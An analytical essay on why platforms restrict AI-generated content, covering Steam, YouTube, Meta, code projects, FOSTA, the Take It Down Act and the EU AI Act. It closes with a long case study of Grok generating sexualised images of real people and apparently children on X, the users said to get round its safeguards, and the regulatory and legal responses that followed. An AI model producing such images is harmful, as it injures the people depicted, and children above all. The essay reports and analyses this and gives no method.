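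The courts had not settled the copyright question in the meantime, so a change in the law cannot explain Valve's change of mind. In a statement quoted by Sports Illustrated, Valve attributed the change to "improving our understanding of the landscape and risks". Valve also had a commercial reason. TechRadar's *Valve softens its stance on AI-generated content* (2024) reports the company's goal of "shipping as many games as possible on Steam", and refusing games made with AI tools cost Valve more as more developers used them.

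Valve found a cheaper precaution than a ban, a promise from developers, just as a malware scanner would serve the code host better than a ban. A small developer's promise may be worth little if the developer cannot pay damages, but it discourages people who know they have copied something. Valve kept one prohibition, on sexual content that AI generates during play. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve announce new policy and player reporting system* reports that Valve said it would revisit its decision in light of "the legal progress around AI".

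The second change fits the copyright explanation less well. The 2024 rules specifically targeted copyright-infringing material, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content*. In January 2026, Valve clarified that developers need not disclose code helpers and similar tools, and that it was mainly interested in AI content in the game, its shop page and its marketing (Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*). AI-written code can infringe copyright just as pictures can, so a rule that covers pictures but exempts code helpers makes more sense as a way to inform customers, who don't see the code.

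Meta's rules on AI-generated videos became more lenient as its duties in Europe grew. From 2020 it removed certain deepfake videos that made people appear to say things they had not said. The DSA's risk duties began to apply to Facebook and Instagram in August 2023. In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, advised it to rely more on labels and less on removal. Meta announced in April that it would do so, and in July it stopped removing AI-generated videos solely for being manipulated. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more exposure simply led to more removal. But prominent labels are one of the measures the DSA lists, so Meta could leave the videos up and still argue that it was reducing the risk.

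YouTube's disclosure rule began in March 2024, shortly after the European Parliament approved the AI Act and more than two years before that law's labelling duties applied. At first YouTube relied on creators' honesty and left penalties for later, as *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* explains. Its current page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, says it may remove videos from creators who consistently fail to disclose AI, or suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme. The page also requires disclosure when AI-generated music is the main focus of a video, which an earlier version, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, did not list. The tightening in 2026 is consistent with preparation for the AI Act, but the music requirement goes further than the Act's deepfake rule, because an original AI song that imitates nobody is not a deepfake.

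### Similar exposure, different rules

Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated images in September 2022 because of doubts about who owned them and about the rights of people shown in them. Adobe Stock, a competitor, began accepting them that December if contributors labelled them and had the necessary rights. Both companies sell images to businesses that expect to use them without being sued, so their legal exposure was broadly similar, but their commercial interests differed. Adobe was about to release its own image generator, while Getty was about to sue the maker of one for training on its photographs. In 2023 Getty launched a generator trained on images it had licensed, and promised to protect customers against copyright claims. This supports Getty's stated reason for the ban, because it accepted AI once it controlled the source of the training data.

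QEMU and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are an even closer comparison. Both require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. In June 2025, QEMU decided that nobody could confidently certify this for AI-generated code and refused to accept it. The kernel's maintainers accept AI-assisted code if a person certifies it, takes responsibility for it and discloses the tool. The two projects face nearly the same legal uncertainty, but their maintainers differ in how much of it they will tolerate and how much they value AI's help.

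Music services divide in a similar way. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, but it continues to allow AI-generated music. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where fans buy recordings directly from musicians, banned music made wholly or largely by AI. Spotify pays rights holders from shared revenue, so spam can take money from real artists, which it can address by filtering out the spam. Bandcamp sells a connection with human musicians, which even a lawful AI-generated album could undermine.

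### Reviewers' time and the limits of detection

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released it. The answers looked plausible but were often wrong, and users could post them much faster than volunteers could check them. Section 230 protects the forum from most claims over a user's bad advice, so legal exposure does not explain the ban. The sceptic's premise that companies restrict material only when it exposes them to serious legal loss is also false for AI-generated material.

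The company and its volunteer moderators disagreed about how to enforce the ban. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI, because detection methods were unreliable and it feared they were driving away genuine users. Many moderators went on strike the following month. Both sides were arguing about a site with the same legal exposure, but the moderators had to deal with the bad answers, while the company had more to lose from false accusations.

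The same shortage of reviewers affected arXiv. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped considering survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. The rule applies however an author wrote the paper, so moderators do not have to guess whether the author used AI. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, similarly stopped paying for reports of security flaws after people sent them too many false ones written with AI.

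These cases suggest that a ban on AI-generated code is more likely to come from the people who review it than from the company that hosts it. A project's maintainers have to read every change they accept, whereas GitHub doesn't have to read a program before hosting it and also sells an AI tool for writing programs. QEMU gave a legal reason for its ban, but Gentoo, which produces a version of Linux, also cited quality and ethics when it banned AI-generated contributions in 2024.

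Many platforms require disclosure of AI-generated material instead of banning it, partly because it is hard to detect. When YouTube introduced its disclosure rule, it admitted that enforcement would be difficult, according to Boing Boing's *YouTube requires realistic AI to be labeled* (2024). YouTube now adds some labels automatically and lets creators correct most mistakes. Creators cannot remove a label if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, or if the file carries C2PA metadata, a technical record of how it was made. A wrong label does less harm than a wrong deletion, so a platform can label videos using a detector that is too unreliable to use safely for bans.

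YouTube tells creators that disclosing AI use will not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Its disclosure rule therefore gives little sign that advertisers also care about AI-generated videos, though they may. Pressure from payment companies much more clearly influenced Civitai's ban on models of real people.

### FOSTA and the closures of 2018

A platform may still drop a whole category of lawful material if a new law makes the category legally risky. Congress created the 2018 exception to Section 230 through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The Act also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

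The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Within two days, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section, including ordinary dating advertisements, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums connected with sex work in the same week. President Trump did not sign the bill until 11 April, so these companies acted before anyone could have prosecuted them under it.

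In June 2021, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision. Prosecutors already had other laws that worked, including those they had used against Backpage. No court had awarded damages under the Act by then.

Craigslist's decision may have been rational. Even a small reduction in risk is worthwhile if the possible loss is enormous, and Craigslist gave up little because it earned almost nothing from personals. FOSTA shows that expected exposure can lead a platform to ban a category even when courts later impose few penalties. But FOSTA targeted a particular category, and operators could go to prison for violating it, whereas no comparable American law targets AI-generated code.

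### The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule

Congress came closer to that approach with sexual images. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

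A valid request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement of good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent, and contact details. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation, so ignoring 200 valid requests could cost about $10.6 million. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, so a victim cannot sue the platform under the Act.

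An experiment from before the Act suggests why the legal duty matters. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to create 50 nude images of fictional people and posted them on X from ten accounts. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 images under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement, then monitored the images for three weeks.

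| Reported as | Images removed | Accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual nudity | 0 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Copyright infringement | 25 of 25, all within 25 hours | 5 of 5, temporarily |

The material and the platform were the same, so the difference must lie in how X handled the two kinds of report. X risked losing its copyright safe harbour if it ignored the copyright reports, while Section 230 protected it if it ignored the reports of non-consensual nudity. Li, quoted in Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, concludes that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". That is a fair reading of X in 2024, though a test of one company with 50 images cannot establish it for others. The experiment also shows that a platform's published rules can differ from its practice. X had banned these images although no law required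 it to, but it did not enforce the ban in this test.

The copyright reports were probably invalid as well, because American law gives no copyright to an image that AI generates without sufficient human authorship. X removed all 25 images anyway, presumably taking them for photographs.

Early checks suggest that most platforms offer a way to report images under the new Act. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a reporting route on all but Apple's App Store, though some were hard to find and Bluesky's required an account. Smaller sites responded too. For example, Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires the same four items as the Act. It is harder to establish whether platforms remove the images within 48 hours, and Techdirt's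 *Hey Platforms* urged them to include figures on this in their transparency reports.

The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline. The day after the deadline, it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that it did not name, according to Orrick. In September it was still asking the public to report platforms that failed to respond (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). The agency does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the Act yet.

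The Act may have little effect on sites that exist to share such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums between November 2024 and September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill in late April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a critical service provider. The study estimated how many deepfake posts each forum would have had without these events, based on activity in other pornographic categories. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums.

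The two events may not have caused the increase on one forum, because it began before the bill passed and AI tools were improving throughout the period. The study ended before the 48-hour duty applied, but it found no evidence that the forums were taking images down. A forum whose users come for illegal images would lose its business if it obeyed the law, so only a high chance of punishment is likely to change what it does.

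### Labels under the EU's AI Act

The EU has concentrated on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. EU legislators postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but left the labelling duties largely untouched, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. Three of those duties matter most here:

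- A company that supplies a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- A company that supplies a generator of text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.
- Someone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

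Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. That deadline has just passed, so there is hardly any evidence yet on how well companies are complying. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These duties apply to the companies that supply AI systems and the people who use them professionally. A platform does not break Article 50 merely because it hosts somebody else's unlabelled deepfake. YouTube must mark what its own generator produces, but Article 50 does not require it to ask creators about videos they made elsewhere, and hobbyists have no duty to disclose. For the largest platforms, the legal pressure to label uploads comes mainly from the DSA. The AI Act makes labelling easier, because platforms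 can read the marks it requires other companies' generators to leave in files.

Article 50 gives a code host no reason to ban AI-generated programs. It requires disclosure, which is much less burdensome for a platform than a ban.

### Do notice systems make platforms remove too much?

A platform that fears a penalty for ignoring a valid complaint may remove lawful material too. The Take It Down Act illustrates the incentive. Let q be the probability that a request is valid, c the chance that the FTC punishes a failure to act on it, and V what the platform gains by keeping the image. A platform that cares only about money will remove the image if

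q × c × $53,088 > V

If the image is worth $1 to the platform and the FTC punishes one violation in a hundred, removing it costs less whenever q is above 0.19%, or about one in 530. The Act also protects platforms that remove an image wrongly but in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Indicator, expects platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never", and worries about malicious reports against trans people and sex workers.

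Researchers have tested this incentive by complaining about material that was plainly lawful. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century essay with ten internet providers, then sent them copyright complaints from an invented owner. Seven took the essay down, although the page said its copyright had expired. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2015) lists similar results from Britain and India. It also notes that many researchers in this field had a particular interest in free expression, and that there is less evidence from people harmed by online material.

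*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), the most detailed study, concerns American copyright notices. For its first part, the researchers questioned nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most of the services said they removed material when they were unsure about a claim, and four removed everything reported to them. One described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Services with loyal communities were more willing to refuse, partly because users might otherwise leave. GitHub's decision to restore youtube-dl fits that pattern.

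The researchers also checked random samples from more than 108 million requests, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the requests in the main sample were of questionable validity. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* gives the size of that sample as 1,827 requests. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of the sample. Excluding that person's requests, the proportion was 36.8%.

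Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, add that Google removed 58.8% of the links in the image search notices. Suppose Google accepted every request that raised no questions, about 30% of the total. The remaining removals, roughly 29% of the total, must then have come from questionable requests:

58.8% − 29.7% = 29.1%

That would be about half of everything Google removed. The estimate is rough because it treats requests and links as the same thing, and because a badly written notice can still identify a real infringement. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the samples consist mostly of notices to Google and so cannot support a claim about all takedown requests. The objection is sound, and Google did help fund the research, but the interviews with other services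 suggest the same thing.

The evidence outside copyright is less consistent. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they mishandled complaints about illegal posts. Despite this threat, Twitter received 264,000 complaints in the first six months of enforcement and blocked or removed only 11% of the reported content, according to Digiday's *‘Before, it was a black box’*.

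The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* seems to show the opposite. It collected nearly 1.3 million comments from Facebook and YouTube and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, with the highest figures in Germany. These percentages are weak evidence of fear of the law, however, because the pages where people posted the comments also had their own rules, and the people running them may delete insults simply because they dislike them. Sweden had no equivalent of the German law, yet 94.6% of the deleted comments there were legal on both platforms.

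Platforms can also be too slow to remove illegal material. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) examined a year of EU data from five major platforms and found that some illegal content stayed up for weeks or months. In its simulations, removing such content within hours greatly reduced how many people saw it, but removing it after the longer delays found in the data did not. The same platform can delete too much after one kind of complaint and too little after another, as X did with the AI-generated nudes.

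Higher penalties for missing illegal material would probably make wrongful removal more common. Fiala and Husovec tested another approach in a laboratory game. One player acted as a platform and had limited time to decide whether to remove reported content. Another acted as the content's creator and could pay to object, but in the basic version an objection had only a 25% chance of taking effect. In the alternative version, the creator could take the dispute to an outside body, and the platform had to cover the fee if it lost. More of the final decisions were correct in this version, and the players' total earnings did not fall. Most of the improvement came from creators challenging mistakes, since the platforms' own decisions became more accurate only in easy cases.

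Similarly, the DSA requires a platform to pay the fees if a user wins before one of the law's independent settlement bodies. The Take It Down Act gives the person who posted an image no comparable right to have it restored.

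## Grok's sexualised images as a test case

Most of the platforms compared so far were deciding what to do with AI-generated material from other people. In January 2026, X was dealing with images made by Grok, a chatbot built by its parent company, xAI. Grok had been turning photographs of real people into sexualised images at users' request and posting the results on X. Section 230 gives a company little protection for what its own model produces, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. If a company's legal exposure predicts how it treats AI-generated material, it should have been a good predictor of how X treated these images.

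Elon Musk controlled both companies. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, so the later lawsuits name SpaceX. xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

### The scale of the problem

Grok's image generator and editor became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit, as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). People on X could ask Grok to alter pictures posted by others. A "Spicy" mode also turned AI-generated images into sexualised video clips.

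The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had made. It estimated that people had used Grok to create and post about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the rate the states quote, 190 images a minute, fits eleven:

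3,000,000 ÷ (11 × 1,440 minutes) = 189 per minute

The estimate for children is based on a small number of images. If 23,000 of 4.6 million appeared to show children, the sample would have contained about 100 of them. Chance alone could therefore make the estimate about a fifth too high or too low, but the total would still be many thousands. The 3 million figure is statistically more certain but harder to interpret. It is not a count of crimes, because it includes images of real people in sexualised poses or revealing clothing, some of which may have been lawful.

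Oregon's Department of Justice said that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the study were still publicly accessible on X a week or more after researchers identified them. Even if X had only hosted the images, it would have had reason to remove them.

Oregon also cites the reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the US clearing house for such reports. These rose 88%, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence than the image count, because better detection also produces more reports and the totals were not limited to Grok. The quality of the reports may matter more. According to the complaint, xAI had submitted more than 135,000 since the start of 2025, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the others lacked necessary information.

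### What X changed, and when

X's first public response was to warn its users. At the start of January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning treated Grok as a tool and the user as the one responsible for what it produced, and restrictions on Grok itself came later.

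| Date in 2026 | What X or xAI did | What had happened beforehand | What the timing suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | Warned users against making illegal images | Complaints about the images were spreading | A reaction to publicity |
| 9 January | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers | The UK regulator, Ofcom, had asked X for an explanation on 5 January | A reaction to political pressure |
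| 14 January | Stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation, and the UK had announced new offences. California announced an investigation the same day | Outside pressure, though not which part of it |
| By 14 October | Closed a gap in X's age checks for pornography in the UK | Ofcom had found that some users without a verified age could still see it | A direct response to the regulator |

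Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) describes the subscriber limit as a response to political pressure. The limit was a strange way to deal with possibly illegal material, because anyone willing to pay could still request it. It would have reduced the number of images and perhaps made users easier to trace, while keeping the feature for the subscribers who brought in revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after this first limit, on 10 and 11 January, so their decisions cannot explain it, but they may have contributed to the broader one.

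By 14 January the company faced several threats. Ofcom had opened its investigation two days earlier. MLex's *UK presses Ofcom on X's Grok probe timeline, prepares for intimate-image offenses* reported that the UK would bring new offences into force that week for creating or requesting intimate images without consent. US lawmakers had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and Tumblr and Parler had both eventually given in to that kind of threat. These events were so close together that nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the company acted because it feared a fine, a ban or the loss of its phone apps. It might also have acted without any of these threats, once it saw how people were using the tool.

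The change to age checks has a clearer cause. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom identified a specific fault, X corrected it, and Ofcom then narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and complaints. X therefore benefited from complying. Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok at the same time, but without their dates they cannot be matched to a particular event.

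### British and EU regulators

The British investigation remains open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns whether X properly assessed the risks of illegal content and harm to children, and whether it met its duties to protect users. In October, Ofcom said it was deciding whether X had met its duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Outside estimates suggest X's revenue is about $3 billion a year, 10% of which would be $300 million.

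Ofcom's powers cover only part of what happened. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* explains that the investigation covers people seeing and sharing the images on X, but not the use of Grok to make them. The relevant offence was not yet in force, and the Act did not list it among the priorities for platforms. In February, Ofcom (2026) set out the Act's limits for AI chatbots more generally. Britain could therefore pursue X as a host more easily than xAI as the maker of the tool. Section 230 makes the American position almost the reverse, with the toolmaker easier to pursue than the host.

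The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. X's fine from December 2025 was unrelated to Grok's images, and the Commission has not so far fined X over them. It can examine whether X assessed the risks of Grok's image tools before adding them, without having to decide who created each picture.

### The Paris investigation

French prosecutors were already investigating X when the images appeared. The investigation began in January 2025 over alleged fraudulent data extraction and later expanded to include Holocaust denial by Grok. On 3 February 2026, police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists seven suspected offences. Three concern Grok's images: complicity in possessing sexual images of minors, complicity in distributing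 such images as an organised group, and violating people's rights to their own image through sexual deepfakes.

X said it "categorically denies any wrongdoing" and called the search "law enforcement theater" with political aims. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said the purpose was to make X comply with French law.

Prosecutors asked Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk did not appear. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced it had opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If any of them fails to answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as being placed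 under formal investigation. The prosecutors' request is not a finding of guilt, and the judges do not have to grant it.

The inquiry could put individuals in prison, which makes it a test of the idea that personal penalties change companies' behaviour. So far it offers little support for that idea. January's main restrictions came before the search and the summons, so neither could have caused them, though the wider investigation might have contributed. France also lacks the leverage over Musk that it had over Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, after arresting him, so Musk could miss his interview without being detained.

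### American investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, then sent the company a letter demanding that it stop and giving it five days to confirm what it was doing in response. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites the state's laws on sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse, and its Unfair Competition Law. On 23 January, attorneys general from more than two dozen states demanded more broadly that xAI make Grok unable to produce such images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). They also noted that the Take It Down Act would become enforceable in May.

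Private plaintiffs have also filed a proposed class action, alleging that users turned the plaintiffs' childhood photographs into abuse material with Grok's tools (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*).

Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the images on 23 November, more than ten months after the restrictions began. They brought separate but coordinated cases against SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under their consumer protection laws. Both states accuse the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while knowing that the safeguards were inadequate. Oregon also calls some of the companies' practices "unconscionable" as well as misleading. The states want court orders, civil penalties, legal costs and the return of illegal profits.

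Like the states suing OpenAI, Virginia and Oregon can base much of their case on the companies' own promises, whoever counts as the author of the images. They still have to show that the companies gave consumers a misleading picture of the safeguards. The companies can reply that a policy of "zero tolerance" describes what they punish and does not promise that nobody will break the rules. That reply would be less convincing if, as Oregon alleges, xAI did not test the tool properly before release, filter requests and results, commission outside evaluations, or monitor how people were getting around its restrictions.

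### The companies' defence

SpaceXSI answered the two states the same day. In the statement Silverman quotes, the company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated. It says that people who tried to make such material did so "by deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and worked hard to circumvent its safeguards. When some succeeded, it says, "we acted promptly to tighten its protections". The company says its software now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every result afterwards. It also says it reports offenders to the police, and it wants those individuals prosecuted.

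Part of this defence is sound. Some users did set out to make illegal images, and no filter stops everyone. The company also restricted Grok within about two weeks, long before any court ordered it to. But the company describes its prompt and output screening in the present tense, which does not address Oregon's allegation about the period when the tool was released. The scale of use also makes it hard to believe that most of the sexualised images came from people defeating elaborate protections. The company could fairly reply that the 3 million included images its rules allowed, and that its statement concerns only explicit images of minors and real people.

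In January, Musk made the stronger claim that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement covered only nudity and his own knowledge, so it does not contradict the campaign group's estimate of sexualised images and is a poor answer to the wider problem.

Later tests suggest that the January restrictions were incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician still accessible on Grok's website. The measure that X announced on 14 January applied to the Grok account on X, so it may not have covered material on the website. When the states sued in November, they alleged that Grok could still produce sexualised images without consent. None of these sources gives a rate to compare with the January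 count, so they do not show how much the restrictions reduced the problem.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On 14 July, xAI sued one of its own users for the first time. The defendant is a South Carolina man whom prosecutors had already charged with sexually exploiting minors. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI filed the complaint in a federal court in Texas. xAI accuses him of getting round Grok's safeguards to turn ordinary photographs into explicit images without the subjects' consent.

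The lawsuit turns the warning X issued in early January into legal action. If the user is the wrongdoer and xAI is another of his victims, the episode starts to look like something users did, rather than xAI. The suit also partly meets a demand from the attorneys general that xAI take action against the people who made the images.

But a victory over this man would do little to protect xAI from claims by anyone else. One court could find that he broke his contract with xAI and another that xAI misled consumers about its safeguards, because the two claims concern different conduct. He is also an unusual defendant, since xAI says he went to considerable trouble to defeat its protections, whereas the states object that the company had left those protections weak for everyone. A case against somebody who used the ordinary editing feature in early January, before the restrictions, would test xAI's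 theory much better, but it would also be much more embarrassing for the company to bring.

### What SpaceX told its investors

A company selling shares to the public has to disclose the risks to its business, so SpaceX's filings give some idea of what it expected to lose. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported in April that the company had warned the investigations could reduce its access to markets. The public version of the filing, released on 20 May, named Grok's "Spicy" mode as a source of regulatory and reputational risk and mentioned "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" (quoted in Gizmodo).

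*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December 2025 for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. In August, SpaceX disclosed $354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The two figures may not cover the same cases, so the lower figure does not show that the risk from Grok had shrunk. Economía Digital's *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok* (2026) links the $354 million to litigation over both X and Grok, and reports that SpaceX intends to defend itself vigorously.

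SpaceX (2026) held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. The August provision would use up very little of it:

$354 million ÷ $51.3 billion = 0.7%

On that measure, SpaceX could easily pay its expected legal losses. But the provision leaves out losses that are possible but not yet probable, losses nobody can estimate, and revenue SpaceX would lose if countries blocked Grok. A settlement the size of Meta's $17.1 billion agreement with the states would take a third of SpaceX's cash. Nothing suggests that Virginia and Oregon alone could obtain that much, though other states are still investigating.

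In May, four months after the outcry, SpaceX still listed "Spicy" among its features. It had evidently decided to warn investors about the mode rather than give it up. Such a warning also helps protect the company if shareholders later complain that it hid the risk, so it is stronger evidence that SpaceX's lawyers had noticed the danger than that its managers feared it.

### Were weak safeguards a commercial choice?

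The states say the companies knew the risks and took them for growth. Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits" and removed industry-standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". It says weak safeguards were, for these companies, "not a failure but a feature". According to The Record, the states point to the marketing of "Spicy" mode and of Grok's "rebellious streak", and Grok's user base grew very quickly that December. By the end of March, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features.

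If this is right, legal exposure failed to predict the launch because the company considered that exposure and accepted it, expecting to gain more in revenue than it would lose in legal costs.

This reasoning can explain too much, because anyone can rescue a failed prediction by assuming afterwards that the revenue must have been large. The marketing shows that xAI wanted customers who liked fewer restrictions, but not that it wanted Grok to undress real people, let alone children. A company could deliberately sell lawful sexual material and be careless about the rest. Civitai, which hosts image models, banned models of real people but kept its sexual material, so a company can make the two decisions separately.

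xAI may also have misjudged the risk. A tool that seemed unlikely to attract much official attention in December had attracted several governments by mid-January. Most of the relevant law had not changed in those few weeks, apart from the new British offences, but the chance that somebody would enforce it had risen sharply. Someone who had read only the statutes would have expected strict safeguards from the start and been wrong. Someone who watched the regulators would have done better, correctly expecting new restrictions in January, but might not have guessed that the first of them would leave the tool available to anyone who paid.

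Musk's personal views are another possible explanation. He argued that a British ban on X would be an attack on free speech, and an owner with that much control can accept risks that the managers of an ordinary listed company would avoid. The dates of the restrictions do not show whether the motive was personal or commercial. Internal messages from late 2025 might, and Virginia and Oregon can demand them if their cases reach discovery.
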